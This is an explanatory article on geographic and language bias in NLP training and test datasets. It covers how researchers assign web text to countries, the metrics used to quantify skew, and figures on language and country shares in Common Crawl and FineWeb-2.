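# Geographic and language bias in NLP datasets, and how the choice of sources can reduce it

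## What does it mean for a dataset to over-represent a place or a language?

Geographic and language bias in natural language processing (NLP) datasets is the uneven coverage of countries, languages and cultures in the text used to train and test language technology such as machine translation, search and chatbots. A dataset over-represents a place or a language when it contains more text from or about that place or language than it would under some standard of comparison. This definition doesn't specify what counts as text "from or about" a place, or which standard to use.

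### Corpora and what models learn from them

A corpus is a collection of text used to study language or to train and test language systems. The largest are pretraining corpora, on which a language model first learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word treated as one unit. Much of this text comes from web crawls, which are copies of web pages that software collects by following links. The best known is the archive of Common Crawl, a small American nonprofit. Baack (2024), in *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich*, found that at least 30 of 47 text-generating models released between 2019 and October 2023 used it, and that it supplied more than 80% of the tokens in the training data for OpenAI's GPT-3. The archive held about 9.5 petabytes by mid-2023, but it is not a representative sample of the web. Its software prioritises sites that many other sites link to, so the sites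 of communities with little presence online are less likely to be included.

A labelled dataset is usually far smaller than a pretraining corpus. Each item includes the answer a system should give, such as the names in a news article or the reply to a question. Developers use the dataset to train a system for one task or to test how well it performs. Nobody could label a pretraining corpus by hand, or even read it all, so a model has to learn from the text alone.

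A language model learns the imbalances in its corpus through frequencies. At each position in a text, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that came next a little more probable. Over billions of positions, this pushes the predictions towards the proportions in the corpus. Suppose a Spanish corpus contains *coger el autobús* ("take the bus") eight times for every two occurrences of *tomar el autobús*. When the context doesn't favour either verb, a model that has learned the corpus well will give *coger* about 80% of the probability. *Coger* is the ordinary verb in Spain, but in most of Latin America it means "to have sex". *BERTIN* (2022), which describes an early Spanish language model, reports that the model preferred *coger el autobús*. The model also preferred Spain's verb for driving, *conducir*,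 to the Latin American *manejar*, though less strongly when the sentence contained a Latin American word for "car". So a model can learn a minority usage and still default to the majority usage when the context doesn't indicate where the user is.

### Language, origin, subject and producer

A dataset may be called "Spanish" or "African" because of the language of its text, where the text was written or published, the places it is about, or where the dataset's makers work. These often differ. MasakhaNER is a dataset of text from local sources in African languages, with the names of people, places and organisations labelled. In *Dataset Geography*, Faisal, Wang and Anastasopoulos (2021) traced those names to countries. In the Swahili section, only about 17% were linked to Tanzania, Kenya, Uganda, the Democratic Republic of Congo or Rwanda, where most Swahili speakers live, while the United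 States, France and China were well represented. In the section in Dholuo, a language of Kenya, more than 80% were linked to Kenya. The Swahili figure need not be a fault, since local newspapers carry foreign news, but it shows that text in an African language from African sources can be largely about other places. Translation separates language from subject more completely. The makers of MLQA, a question-answering test in seven languages, translated its questions from English, so the German questions are about the same subjects as the English ones.

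A dataset may also be made outside the country it represents. *AtlasNLP* (Nwatu, Amare and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of more than 13,000 dataset records from the research literature, distinguishes the represented country, whose people, events or language use a dataset contains, from the producer country, where the institution that made it is located. The represented country covers both where a text comes from and what place it is about. Of the 55 records that represent Egypt and have a known producer, only 11% list an Egyptian institution among the makers.

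Datasets are most often labelled by language, but a label such as "Spanish" gives little information about where a text comes from. Monreal (2026), in *El español supera los 640 millones de usuarios potenciales*, puts the number of native Spanish speakers at more than 520 million, and they are the majority in some twenty countries. Web pages seldom state where their authors wrote them. In *Teaching a Multilingual Translation Model Regional Varieties*, de la Torre Veguillas, Gerdt and colleagues (2026) tried to sort the 250.9 million Spanish documents in MADLAD-400, a large web corpus, into text from Spain and text from Latin America. The ending of a web address helped, but they estimated that about 5% of the documents on Spain's domains were Latin American, and many newspapers in Spain publish under .com. They therefore trained a classifier on vocabulary, which worked well on whole documents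 but little better than chance on single sentences. Their strict final rules assigned 71.1 million documents to Spain and 61.9 million to Latin America, leaving almost half of the corpus unassigned.

A dataset can also represent a country without representing all of its languages. In Guatemala, according to the census-based tables in Instituto Cervantes' *Spanish* (2025), 76% of the 18.1 million residents speak Spanish with native proficiency. Another 3.3 million have limited competence in it, and the remaining million or so are mostly speakers of Mayan languages. In Paraguay, where Guaraní is also an official language, the native share is 67%. A developer who gathered only Spanish text from these countries could describe it as Guatemalan or Paraguayan data and still leave out languages that many residents use every day. Even when a dataset includes smaller languages, a count may miss them.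 The language-identification program that de la Torre Veguillas and colleagues used labels Asturian and Aragonese, two small languages of northern Spain, as Spanish, so a count based on such a program adds their text to the Spanish total.

People who share a language or a country can still differ in culture. Spain and Mexico share a language, but CEREAL-es (*el Corpus del Español REAL*), a corpus of Spanish web pages sorted by country, shows differences that a pooled corpus would obscure. Its creators built separate word embeddings for each country, which are lists of numbers that place words close together if they occur in similar contexts. Flowers had more pleasant associations than insects in both countries, but the gap was wider in Spain, perhaps because some insects are food in Mexico. Splitting text by country reveals that difference but still hides differences within each country,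 since "Mexico" averages over everyone who publishes there. For this reason, Nwatu and colleagues warn against treating country labels as complete descriptions of identity or culture. Country counts are still useful because records of where text comes from are easier to find than records of how people live.

### Over-represented compared with whom?

A share of the data means little unless it is compared with a reference population, the group that the corpus is supposed to resemble. The first version of the CEREAL-es corpus has 13.4 million documents whose web addresses identify a country. The table compares their distribution by country with three standards drawn from the Instituto Cervantes's 2025 figures for 21 countries and territories, including Puerto Rico.

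| Country | Share of documents | Share of native speakers | Share of residents | Equal share per country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | 42.6% | 10.3% | 10.1% | 4.8% |
| Mexico | 18.2% | 28.3% | 28.2% | 4.8% |
| Argentina | 14.7% | 10.2% | 9.7% | 4.8% |
| Chile | 8.3% | 4.2% | 4.1% | 4.8% |
| Colombia | 4.8% | 11.3% | 10.8% | 4.8% |
| Uruguay | 1.1% | 0.8% | 0.7% | 4.8% |
| Guatemala | 0.4% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 4.8% |

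Spain, Argentina and Chile have too much text by any of these standards, and Guatemala has too little. For Mexico, Colombia and Uruguay the verdict depends on the column. Mexico has about two thirds of the text that its speakers would warrant, and nearly four times an equal share. Colombia looks almost perfectly represented if every country should count the same, and gets less than half its due if every speaker should. Uruguay is the reverse of Mexico: its 3.6 million speakers have somewhat more than their portion, but the country has about a quarter of an equal one. (The document counts miss sites on .com and other general addresses, so the percentages are rough.)

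Each standard suits a different purpose. Speakers are the natural choice for a system meant to serve a language, but the count depends on who qualifies as a speaker. The 640 million "potential users" that Monreal reports include 95 million people with limited competence and 24 million learners. The table also leaves out the native speakers who live outside the Spanish-speaking countries, about one in ten. Residents are the better standard for a public service in one country. The table's columns for speakers and residents hardly differ, because nearly everyone in most of these countries speaks Spanish. Guatemala is an exception, and a corpus that matched its Spanish speakers exactly would still fail many of its residents. Equal shares make sense mainly in testing, where each country needs enough items for a reliable score.

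The number of internet users is a more contentious baseline. *Mapping Languages* (2020), which describes a web corpus covering many countries, multiplies each country's population by the proportion of people with internet access, so a country of 100 million with half its people online has a "digital population" of 50 million. It then weights the result by income per head, on the ground that richer populations produce more text. If one country has 100 million people, half of them online, and another has 50 million, all online and earning four times as much per head, the expected amounts of text are in the ratio 50 to 200. The smaller country could then supply 80% of a corpus of text from the two without counting as over-represented, although it has only a third of their combined population.

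This adjustment helps show whether a crawl has sampled the existing web evenly. It is a weak standard of fairness, though, because it lowers the expected share of data for countries where people are poor or have poor internet connections. A developer who wants a product to work for people who are only now coming online should compare the corpus with the number of speakers or residents instead.

Faisal and colleagues decline to name a single measure of representativeness because the right one depends on the dataset and its creators' goals. They also point out that a total for a whole language can mislead. For example, an English dataset that mentions only British people and places is entirely about an English-speaking country but represents Nigerian or Jamaican speakers badly.

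### Changing the mix

Developers who find a skew can change which websites, publishers, institutions or communities a corpus draws on (source selection), or change how often existing documents are sampled (reweighting). The translation project of de la Torre Veguillas and colleagues used both. It had only 3,408 pairs of matching Spanish and Aragonese sentences by human writers, so the team counted each pair four times, which gave Aragonese more influence in training but added no new words or topics. *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), on a model for European languages, also describes adjusting how often each language's text recurs in training. For languages with very little digital text, the model's developers also had to turn to local organisations and open archives, which is source selection.

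Official institutional sources are public bodies that publish text in their official capacity, such as parliaments, ministries, courts, United Nations agencies and state broadcasters. They are an obvious source of data because they publish a great deal, often in several languages, and the origin of the text is clear. One example is Europarl, a corpus of European Parliament proceedings. De la Torre Veguillas and colleagues used 120,000 English–Spanish sentence pairs from it to train their model of the Spanish used in Spain, but left it out of their Latin American model because Europarl's Spanish is from Spain. A source can therefore improve a dataset's coverage of one group of speakers while making another group more under-represented.

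### Who bears the cost

Skewed data puts people at a disadvantage when their language, or their way of using it, differs from what the data mostly contain. In *Evaluating Geographic Lexical Knowledge in Large Language Models Across 21 Spanish-Speaking Countries*, Kawasaki (2026) asked ten models which words people in each country use for everyday things, and compared the answers with the judgements of local linguists. None of the models was among the strongest of late 2026. When they had to pick words from a list, nine of the ten did best on Spain, which averaged 0.380 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. All ten did worst on Chile, scoring between 0.125 and 0.152. *It's the same but not the same* (2025) also found Spain's variety the best recognised, and found low scores for Mexican Spanish despite its many speakers.

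Chile's result suggests that counting documents alone is not enough, since the country's share of the text in the table above is about twice its share of speakers. That table is only a rough guide to what the ten models trained on. But Kawasaki also found that scores in this format were more closely associated with how much a country's vocabulary differs from Spain's than with the volume of digital resources. With yes-or-no questions about single words, volume generally mattered more. The difference between Chilean vocabulary and the dominant vocabulary may have lowered Chile's score.

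Speakers of smaller languages face a more basic problem because a system may not produce their language at all. The translation model that de la Torre Veguillas and colleagues started from had no setting for Asturian, and often translated into Spanish when they asked for Aragonese. Developers can easily overlook such failures if their test data have the same gaps as their training data. Faisal and colleagues found almost no people, places or organisations from Kenya, South Africa or Nigeria in the English questions of several widely used tests, so a system could score well on these tests and still serve English speakers in those countries badly.

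## How do researchers measure which places a dataset represents?

To measure geographic skew, researchers assign each text to a place, then compare each place's share of the data with its share of a reference population. Assigning texts to places is the harder step. When Nwatu and colleagues catalogued datasets, they had to note whether the country was stated explicitly or inferred from indirect evidence, such as a regional variety of the language.

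Researchers use web addresses and server locations to estimate where a text was published. They infer which places it is about from the names it mentions, and can now also use language models to identify the countries it concerns. These methods often give different results for the same page, and each fails to assign a location to much of the text.

### Web addresses

Most countries have their own ending for web addresses, called a country-code domain, such as .ca for Canada and .nz for New Zealand. The linguist Jonathan Dunn used these domains to build the Corpus of Global Language Use, which *Mapping Languages* describes. Dunn started with 147 billion archived pages in Common Crawl and kept only those with a country-code domain, which excluded every .com page. Dunn also excluded several domains that people use for reasons unrelated to geography, including .ai (Anguilla), .io (the British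 Indian Ocean Territory) and .tv (Tuvalu). Dunn assigned each remaining page to the country in its address, removed duplicate passages because they are weak evidence about any one country, and identified the language of the rest. The resulting corpus has 423 billion words, with at least a million from each of 158 countries.

A page under .ca counts as text by someone in Canada, whether or not the writer grew up there. In *Mapping Languages and Demographics with Georeferenced Corpora*, Dunn and Adams (2020) tested this assumption on an earlier version of the corpus. They compared the languages that made up at least 5% of each country's text with census records. Outside Russia and Eastern Europe, very few of these languages were missing from the census. They also cite Cook and Brinton, who found that text sorted by domain corresponds to the findings of traditional dialect research. Text under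 a country's domain is therefore usually plausible evidence of which languages people use there.

A site's country-code domain, such as .us, is weak evidence of how much text a country produces. Dunn (2021), in *Global Syntactic Variation in Seven Languages*, compares two versions of a web corpus that uses these domains to assign pages to countries. North America supplied only 1.4% of the words in the earlier version, against 4.8% of the world's population, mostly because few American sites use .us. Eastern Europe supplied 27.4% with 2.4% of the population. In the later version, North America's share was about 12% and Eastern Europe's about 15%. Dunn had processed more pages, raised a limit on the number of pages per country, and added addresses in non-Latin scripts, while the web itself hadn't changed enough to explain the difference. Word counts by country in the two versions had a correlation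 of only 0.29, where 1 is a perfect linear match. A skew in such a corpus may therefore come from its builder's settings as well as from the web.

Countries also differ in how many of their sites use generic endings such as .com. Among the local websites in *LLM-Based Website Classification for Targeted Web Measurements* (2025), 70.4% of the Chinese sites had a generic ending, while only 6.3% of the Indian sites used an ending other than .in. Counting sites by country-code domain would therefore find nearly all of the Indian sites but fewer than a third of the Chinese ones. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025) describes a web corpus in which 77% of Polish documents came from Poland's .pl domain. Many African languages in the corpus had no significant share under any informative country-code domain, so the same method would find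 almost none of their documents. Iceland's .is was often among the ten most common endings for these languages, largely because of bible.is, a religious website.

Parts of a web address other than the country-code domain can also indicate a country. In *FineWeb-CLaR*, Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues (2026) tried to assign a country to each of the 30.9 billion documents in FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two large pretraining corpora. Their program first checks the address for an explicit country setting, then looks up the site in a table of 1.3 million known address patterns, then checks for markers such as /jp/. It uses the country-code domain last, and skips a list of misleading ones that includes .ai, .io, .tv and .co. The team built the table by combining domains with the language tags declared by a sample of Common Crawl pages. The program found a country for only 25.6% of the documents.

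When a web address contains geographic information, models can use it. *MAPLE* (2026) trained small language models on news articles with their web addresses left in the text. The addresses alone, without separate country labels, supplied most of the geographic signal that helped the models give answers suited to a particular place.

### Server location and other signals

Every website has a numerical internet address, and commercial databases list the country where the machine at that address probably is. This method can assign a country even to a .com site, but it finds the server's country, which may not be where the text comes from. Al Ghussin and colleagues give the example of an Egyptian recipe, written in Arabic, on a .com site that a French company's servers deliver. A server lookup would assign the recipe to France.

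The same team compared their labels with server locations and with the country declared for readers in each page's code. Even among the team's most confident labels, only 21.9% matched the server's country and 41.4% matched the declared one. All three agreed for 9.1% of pages. The team reasonably attributes this to the signals measuring different things, but this also means that none of them can be used to verify the others. *LLM-Based Website Classification for Targeted Web Measurements* uses server location more cautiously. Its method assigns a .com site to a country only if the server is on the same continent and the homepage is in the country's main language.

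Social media posts can carry more precise locations. Dunn and Adams collected tweets from within 50 kilometres of 10,000 cities and compared the number of words from each country with the number in their web corpus. The counts were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.05), although they had tried to sample the whole world with both. Several African countries had more Twitter text than expected from their populations, and Dunn and Adams could not tell whether residents or visitors had written it, because a post's location doesn't show where its writer lives.

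### Linking names to countries

Faisal and colleagues looked at what a dataset is about rather than at addresses. Their method, which later researchers have reused and adapted, has three steps.

1. Find the named entities, which are the people, places and organisations that the text names.
2. Link each entity to its entry in Wikidata, a free database in which every entity has its own identifier. The team used mGENRE, a model that reads a marked name in its sentence and generates the most likely entry.
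3. Look up the countries attached to the entry. For a person, these are the countries of birth, death and citizenship. For a place, it is the country that contains it, and for an organisation, the country of its location or headquarters.

Wikidata lists Nicolaus Copernicus's birthplace as Toruń and his place of death as Frombork, both in modern Poland. It lists his citizenship as the Kingdom of Poland, which the method ignores because it is not a present-day country, so Copernicus counts once, for Poland. Albert Einstein counts for both Germany and the United States because he was born in Ulm and died in Princeton. These links depend on the person's life and not on the text, so a sentence about relativity that mentions Einstein adds to the German and American totals wherever its author lives.

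Many languages lack a good program for the first step. The team therefore tried skipping it by marking the whole sentence as one long name and letting mGENRE find the entities. In seven of nine languages in one dataset, the two versions chose the same top entry more than 60% of the time, but agreement was below 40% for the African languages they tested. The country totals changed much less. In the Swahili data, for example, the share linked to the main Swahili-speaking countries was 15.3% with the names marked and 16.9% without. This supports using the shortcut to estimate country totals, though both versions rely on the same linking model and would share its errors.

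The team applied the method to the questions in four question-answering datasets. Their main measure was the in-country share, the percentage of entities linked to countries where many people speak the dataset's language. The figures here are for English.

| Dataset | Where the questions came from | In-country share | Countries never mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Searches that people typed into Google | 80% | 49 |
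| SQuAD | Annotators writing about a given passage | 63% | 93 |
| TyDi-QA | Annotators, working separately in each of 11 languages | 57% | 113 |
| MLQA | Annotators, in English, with translations into other languages | 53% | 80 |

Faisal and colleagues consider Natural Questions an example of good representation. Its questions come from searches by people all over the world, and India is the third most represented country, compared with seventh in SQuAD. They attribute the wide coverage partly to the dataset's size, since a larger set of questions is more likely to mention small countries. The 80% figure also combines all English-speaking countries, so they recommend a second comparison that shows how the in-country share is divided among them.

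### Wealth, population and distance

The team then tested what predicts how often a dataset mentions a country. They fitted a linear regression that predicts the logarithm of a country's entity count from a weighted sum of factors such as its population, its gross domestic product (GDP) and its distance from the places where people speak the language. They fitted the model on four fifths of the data and tested it on the remaining fifth, so that it could not score well just by memorising the data, and did this five times. The table gives the proportion of the variation in the counts that each set of factors explained. The TyDi-QA column averages all 11 languages.

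| Factors | Natural Questions | SQuAD | TyDi-QA | MLQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | 0.535 | 0.516 | 0.507 | 0.561 |
| Population | 0.395 | 0.277 | 0.272 | 0.317 |
| Distance | 0.030 | 0.062 | 0.075 | 0.040 |
| GDP and distance | 0.550 | 0.552 | 0.550 | 0.579 |
| GDP, distance and population | 0.550 | 0.534 | 0.532 | 0.548 |

GDP was the best single predictor for every dataset. Adding population to GDP and distance made the predictions slightly worse for three datasets and left Natural Questions unchanged. Faisal and colleagues take this as further proof that the data are not proportional to population. That conclusion is sound, but population is still relevant, because a country's GDP is its population multiplied by its GDP per head, and GDP per head alone explained less than a fifth of the variation. The datasets favour large economies, through some mixture of many people and high incomes.

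Part of the effect could also come from the measuring tool. Faisal and colleagues suspect that Wikidata covers Western countries better than others, as Wikipedia does. If a Kenyan politician has no Wikidata entry, the method can't count mentions of them, so the dataset appears to mention Kenya less often than it does. The researchers warn that they may be underestimating how well datasets in low-resource languages represent their speakers.

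### Do names show where speakers are?

The method assumes that people mostly write about things near them. To support this, Faisal and colleagues cite work by Kumar and colleagues on classifiers that predict a writer's native language. These classifiers tend to predict Finnish when a text mentions Finland, and German when it mentions Angela Merkel. So names and origins go together often enough to help a classifier, but the method needs the stronger claim that a dataset with few local names is a poor match for its speakers.

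Distance alone explained at most 7.5% of the variation in entity counts, though it should predict them well if speakers mostly discuss nearby places and the datasets represent those speakers. Either the datasets misrepresent their speakers or speakers discuss distant places more than the method assumes, and entity counts can't separate the two explanations. Faisal and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that heavy coverage of the West may reflect what people everywhere care about. *Natural language processing for African languages* (2025) applied the same steps to text in African languages. Seven of the ten countries with the most entities were African, and the others were the United States, the United Kingdom and France. People in former British and French colonies may have good reason to write about the United Kingdom and France.

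Natural Questions comes closest to a direct test because it records what people wanted to know. But the in-country share doesn't depend on where each person asked from. A question from Lagos about Hollywood counts as in-country because people speak English in both Nigeria and the United States.

The method also assumes that named entities are enough to reveal what is local, but much everyday writing contains no names. The phrase *coger el autobús* strongly suggests that the writer is in Spain, though it mentions no person or place. *Where Do Images Come From?* (Basu, Bahl and colleagues, 2026) measured a similar gap in the captions of large image collections that developers use to train image generators. In one collection, Re-LAION, 55.1% of the sampled English captions gave no clue to a country. The figure was 19.8% for captions that mention a flag and 84.8% for those that mention a living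 room. Counting names therefore mostly captures subjects such as flags, hotels and islands, and misses much of home life, where cultures can differ a great deal.

Faisal and colleagues also point out that a Basque dataset could pass their test without ever mentioning the Basque Country. Because Basque speakers live in Spain and France, a dataset full of names from Madrid and Paris would pass.

### Language models as taggers

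Since 2025, researchers have increasingly replaced entity linking with language models that read the whole passage. Basu and colleagues first used Gemini 2.5 Flash to extract any place names from a caption. A program then retrieved the closest matches from GeoNames, a database of the world's place names, and the model chose a country using both the matches and the rest of the caption. The context helps the model distinguish Buffalo the place from the animal, and Cambridge in England from Cambridge in Massachusetts.

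To test this, the team put about 57,000 place names from around the world into real captions. They measured precision, the proportion of assigned countries that were right, and recall, the proportion of correct countries that a method found. Matching words against GeoNames had a recall of 0.80 but a precision of only 0.24, because many ordinary words are also town names. Geoparsepy, an established program for finding places in text, scored 0.49 and 0.55. The language model with GeoNames scored 0.91 and 0.97.

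The gain was larger on sentences about ten countries with small economies, such as Botswana and Tajikistan. A conventional name-recognition program had a recall of only 0.21 on these sentences, about half its score on the worldwide test, while the language model's recall stayed at 0.91. A researcher using the conventional program would have found these countries even rarer in the data than they are. Using the language model, and without Wikidata, the team still found a rank correlation of about 0.82 between a country's GDP and its number of captions. That makes it unlikely that gaps in Wikidata produced the GDP result of Faisal and colleagues, although captions and questions are different kinds of text.

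Smaller models make it practical to tag a whole pretraining corpus this way. In *propella-1*, Idahl, Droste and colleagues (2026) trained three models to label documents with 18 properties, including the countries and regions each document is relevant to. Under their instructions, a Spanish article about Asian markets does not count as Latin American. Using 3,936 graphics processors, they labelled about 500 million documents in three and a half hours. However, they tested the labels only against those of a larger model, Gemini 3 Pro, not against human judgement. They also trained their models on labels from large commercial models. If such models make the same mistakes about a country, the two sets of labels could agree and both be wrong.

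A geolocation system's overall accuracy score can hide the errors that distort a geographic audit. *Large Language Models for Geolocation Extraction in Humanitarian Crisis Response* (2026) describes a more suitable test, which evaluates a system's results across geographic and socioeconomic groups to see whether it serves some regions worse than others. The system uses a language model to mark place names in humanitarian documents, then an agent-based stage to find their coordinates in GeoNames.

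### Turning shares into a score

Once researchers have assigned each text to a country, they can use several formulas to summarise the skew. Suppose countries A, B and C have 50%, 30% and 20% of a language's speakers but supply 80%, 15% and 5% of a dataset.

The representation ratio is a country's share of the data divided by its share of the reference population. Here the ratios are 1.6 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.25 for C, so C has a quarter of the text it would have if text were proportional to speakers. Basu and colleagues add a cut-off, calling a country over-represented if its ratio is at least 1.5 and under-represented if it is below 1/1.5, or about 0.67. By that rule, all three countries are misrepresented. Earlier work on language models used a cut-off of 3, by which only C is misrepresented.

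Ratios don't show how much text a gap involves. Dunn and Adams instead subtract each country's share of the world's population from its share of the corpus. In their web corpus, India was 17.3 percentage points below its population share, and Estonia was 2.9 points above. Estonia's ratio was more than 150 because it has only about 1.3 million people, but India's shortfall involved six times as much text as Estonia's surplus. Subtraction, however, doesn't show how large a gap is relative to a country's expected share. In the three-country example, B and C are both 15 points short, but B is missing half of its expected share and C is missing three quarters.

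Other formulas give one number for the whole dataset. Total variation distance is half the sum of the differences, ignoring their signs:

½ × (|0.80 − 0.50| + |0.15 − 0.30| + |0.05 − 0.20|) = 0.30

This means 30% of the data would have to come from different countries to match the distribution of speakers. The scale runs from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (no overlap).

Kullback–Leibler divergence multiplies each country's share of the data by the logarithm of its ratio, then adds the results:

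0.80 × log₂ 1.6 + 0.15 × log₂ 0.5 + 0.05 × log₂ 0.25 ≈ 0.29 bits

The measure comes from information theory. If the shortest possible code for recording speakers' countries were used to record the documents' countries, it would need an average of 0.29 more bits per document than a code designed for the documents.

The Gini index, which economists use to measure income inequality, is the average absolute difference in share between all pairs of countries (including each country with itself), divided by twice the average share. It is 0 when every country has the same share and approaches 1 when one country out of many has everything. In the example, it is 0.50. The next table compares the measures for four possible datasets, with the same speakers each time.

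| Data from A / B / C | Lowest ratio | Total variation distance | Kullback–Leibler divergence | Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 / 30 / 20 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 80 / 15 / 5 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| 80 / 20 / 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| 5 / 15 / 80 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.50 |

Total variation distance does not change when country C disappears from the data, because B's gain cancels C's loss. The Gini index has a more basic problem because it ignores how many speakers each country has. It is 0.20 for data that match the countries' shares of speakers exactly, and 0.50 whether the largest or the smallest country has 80% of the text. Calculating the index across speakers instead of countries fixes this, and gives 0, 0.315 and 0.66 for the first, second and last rows.

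Kullback–Leibler divergence depends on which distribution comes first. With the speakers first, the example gives 0.36 instead of 0.29, and the dataset without country C gives infinity. This version is therefore useless for most worldwide comparisons, since almost every dataset misses some country. Researchers often use the Jensen–Shannon distance instead, which measures how far each distribution is from the average of the two and lies between 0 and 1. It is 0.28 for the example. Al Ghussin and colleagues used it to compare the mix of topics in one language across countries, and found a distance of 0.079 between Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. To check that this was not due to chance, they repeatedly split the text of single countries at random and compared the halves, and 95% of those distances were below 0.002.

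Many of these studies report correlations, which can be the most misleading measure. In the 80/15/5 example, the correlation between speakers and data is 0.98 and the countries' ranks match perfectly, even though C has only a quarter of its proportional share. *Mapping Languages* reports a correlation of 0.43 between population and words per country, which is a clear warning of uneven representation, but a high correlation would not have ruled it out.

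No formula can correct for a poor sample or for text that cannot be linked to a place. In an early analysis by Al Ghussin and colleagues, the whole Caribbean seemed to have too little text on the cultural topics they tracked. The gap disappeared when they used the full corpus, because their sample contained only about 2% of the English documents. In 34% of the language and country combinations they studied, a single website supplied more than half of the documents, so a large document count may come mostly from one publisher.

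Text that can't be located can affect the result even more. Suppose the 80/15/5 split describes only the 25.6% of documents that an address-based program can place. The total variation distance for the whole dataset could be 0 if the remaining documents offset the skew, or about 0.45 if they all came from country A. A skew score is hard to interpret unless the researcher also reports how much of the data it covers.

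## How uneven are the datasets in use now?

Recent web crawls contain far more English text, and far more text from European addresses, than would be proportionate to the numbers of English speakers and European residents. Research datasets also concentrate on a few countries. Web crawls and research datasets need separate measurements because nobody decides how many web pages a language will have, while researchers choose which people and places their datasets cover. Researchers often don't record that choice clearly in their papers, so we know less about the imbalance in research datasets than about the imbalance on the web.

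### Languages in web crawls

Common Crawl publishes a new archive about once a month, with statistics on the main language of each page, as identified by a program called Compact Language Detector 2 (CLD2). *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (Mortazavi, Salehi and Veisi, 2026) reports that English was the main language of 40.6% of pages in an archive from July 2026. Persian accounted for 0.70% and Arabic for 0.65%, although Arabic has many more speakers.

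Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026), in *M-GATE*, list the shares of 30 languages in a March 2026 archive alongside estimates of how many people speak each language, including as a second language. The table shows twelve of the 30. Its last column is each language's share divided by its number of speakers, scaled so that English is 1.

| Language | Speakers (millions) | Share of pages | Pages per speaker (English = 1) |
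|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1,500+ | 41.06% | 1 |
| Chinese (simplified characters) | 1,100 | 4.99% | 0.17 |
| Spanish | 560 | 4.66% | 0.30 |
| Arabic | 370 | 0.65% | 0.06 |
| German | 135 | 5.98% | 1.6 |
| Tamil | 85 | 0.049% | 0.02 |
| Tagalog | 80 | 0.010% | 0.005 |
| Kinyarwanda | 13 | 0.003% | 0.008 |
| Czech | 10 | 1.15% | 4.2 |
| Tigrinya | 10 | 0.001% | 0.004 |
| Basque | 0.75 | 0.049% | 2.4 |
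| Icelandic | 0.37 | 0.038% | 3.8 |

Tamil and Basque have the same share of pages, though Tamil has more than 100 times as many speakers. Czech and Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and Ethiopia, have about 10 million speakers each, but Czech has roughly a thousand times as many pages. Several small European languages are more over-represented than English, measured by pages per speaker. English dominates the total because so many people use it.

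A language can have a low share of a dataset even if the country where it is spoken publishes a lot online. Burkert and colleagues point out that the Philippine web is largely in English, so many Tagalog speakers probably read and write in English online. A model trained on this text could answer many questions about the Philippines correctly and still write poor Tagalog.

The shares also depend on CLD2, which can identify only 160 languages. Burkert and colleagues warn that it probably undercounts languages in non-Latin scripts, including Tigrinya. Undercounting could explain part of Tamil's low figure, but Tamil's true share would have to be almost fifty times its measured share to match English per speaker. Tagalog, which uses the Latin alphabet, is even further behind.

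These figures matter to users because models tend to handle a language better when it has a larger share of pages. Burkert and colleagues had more than 50 models translate English sentences into 29 languages and back, then scored how much of the meaning survived. The scores correlated at 0.86 with the logarithm of a language's share of pages, so quality tended to rise by a similar amount with each tenfold increase in share. The correlation doesn't prove that more pages alone would help, because developers also put more work into the larger languages. Newer models have narrowed the gap between languages.

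### Countries in web crawls

Common Crawl also groups pages by the continent of their country-code domain. In the archives for early 2026, European domains had 29.7% of all pages and Asian domains 8.9%. South America had 3.0%, North America 1.6%, Oceania 1.5% and Africa 0.6%. The North American figure is misleading because few American sites use .us. More than half of all pages were on .com, .org and other domains that Common Crawl doesn't assign to a continent.

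Those unassigned pages could not plausibly make up for Africa's low share. Africa has nearly a fifth of the world's population, and to have the same share of pages, it would have to supply about a third of the unassigned ones.

Page counts differ more sharply between individual countries. The figures below are for a March 2025 Common Crawl archive of about 2.7 billion pages.

| Domain | Pages (millions) |
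|---|---|
| .de (Germany) | 103.1 |
| .cz (Czechia) | 28.3 |
| .in (India) | 17.9 |
| .cat (Catalan language and culture) | 2.9 |
| .pk (Pakistan) | 2.4 |
| .ng (Nigeria) | 1.6 |
| .is (Iceland) | 1.6 |

Nigeria has more than 200 million people and Iceland fewer than 400,000, yet their domains had almost the same number of pages. Some of Iceland's pages, such as those on bible.is, are unrelated to the country, and Nigerian publishers may often prefer .com, so the table can't give an exact ratio between the two countries. But a developer who selected pages by country domain, the easiest way to build a national corpus, would find about as many for Nigeria as for Iceland.

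### FineWeb-2

Before training on a raw archive, developers usually extract the text, remove duplicates and discard pages they consider poor. FineWeb-2, one of the corpora to which Al Ghussin and colleagues tried to assign countries, was made this way and is widely used. It covers over 1,000 languages and has about 5 billion documents from 96 Common Crawl archives, according to *EngGPT2* (2026), which describes a model trained partly on it. The model's developers used only five of those languages, all from western Europe.

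*Apertus* (2025), which describes an open multilingual model, gives each language's share of FineWeb-2's documents.

| Language | Share of documents |
|---|---|
| Russian | 13.3% |
| Mandarin Chinese | 12.7% |
| German | 9.4% |
| Spanish | 8.9% |
| Japanese | 8.2% |
| French | 7.3% |
| Italian | 4.8% |
| Portuguese | 4.2% |
| Polish | 3.0% |
| Dutch | 2.9% |

These ten languages have about 75% of the documents, and more than a thousand others share the rest. Czech has 62.7 million documents and Standard Arabic 57.8 million, though the corpus lists other varieties of Arabic separately. In some smaller languages, a few publishers supply much of the text. For example, *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) found that state media supplied 17.8% of the Uyghur pages.

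FineWeb-2 contains no English text, which is in a separate corpus, FineWeb. Together they contain 30.9 billion documents, about five in six of them in English. That is twice the English share of raw pages in recent Common Crawl archives. Both corpora draw on Common Crawl, so much of the difference must come from how their makers selected, filtered and deduplicated pages.

The mix of languages a model trains on can also differ from the mix in the source corpus. The Apertus developers kept only the top 10% or 33% of FineWeb-2's documents by quality in 20 languages they classed as high-resource, or rich in digital text. They sampled the other languages at random.

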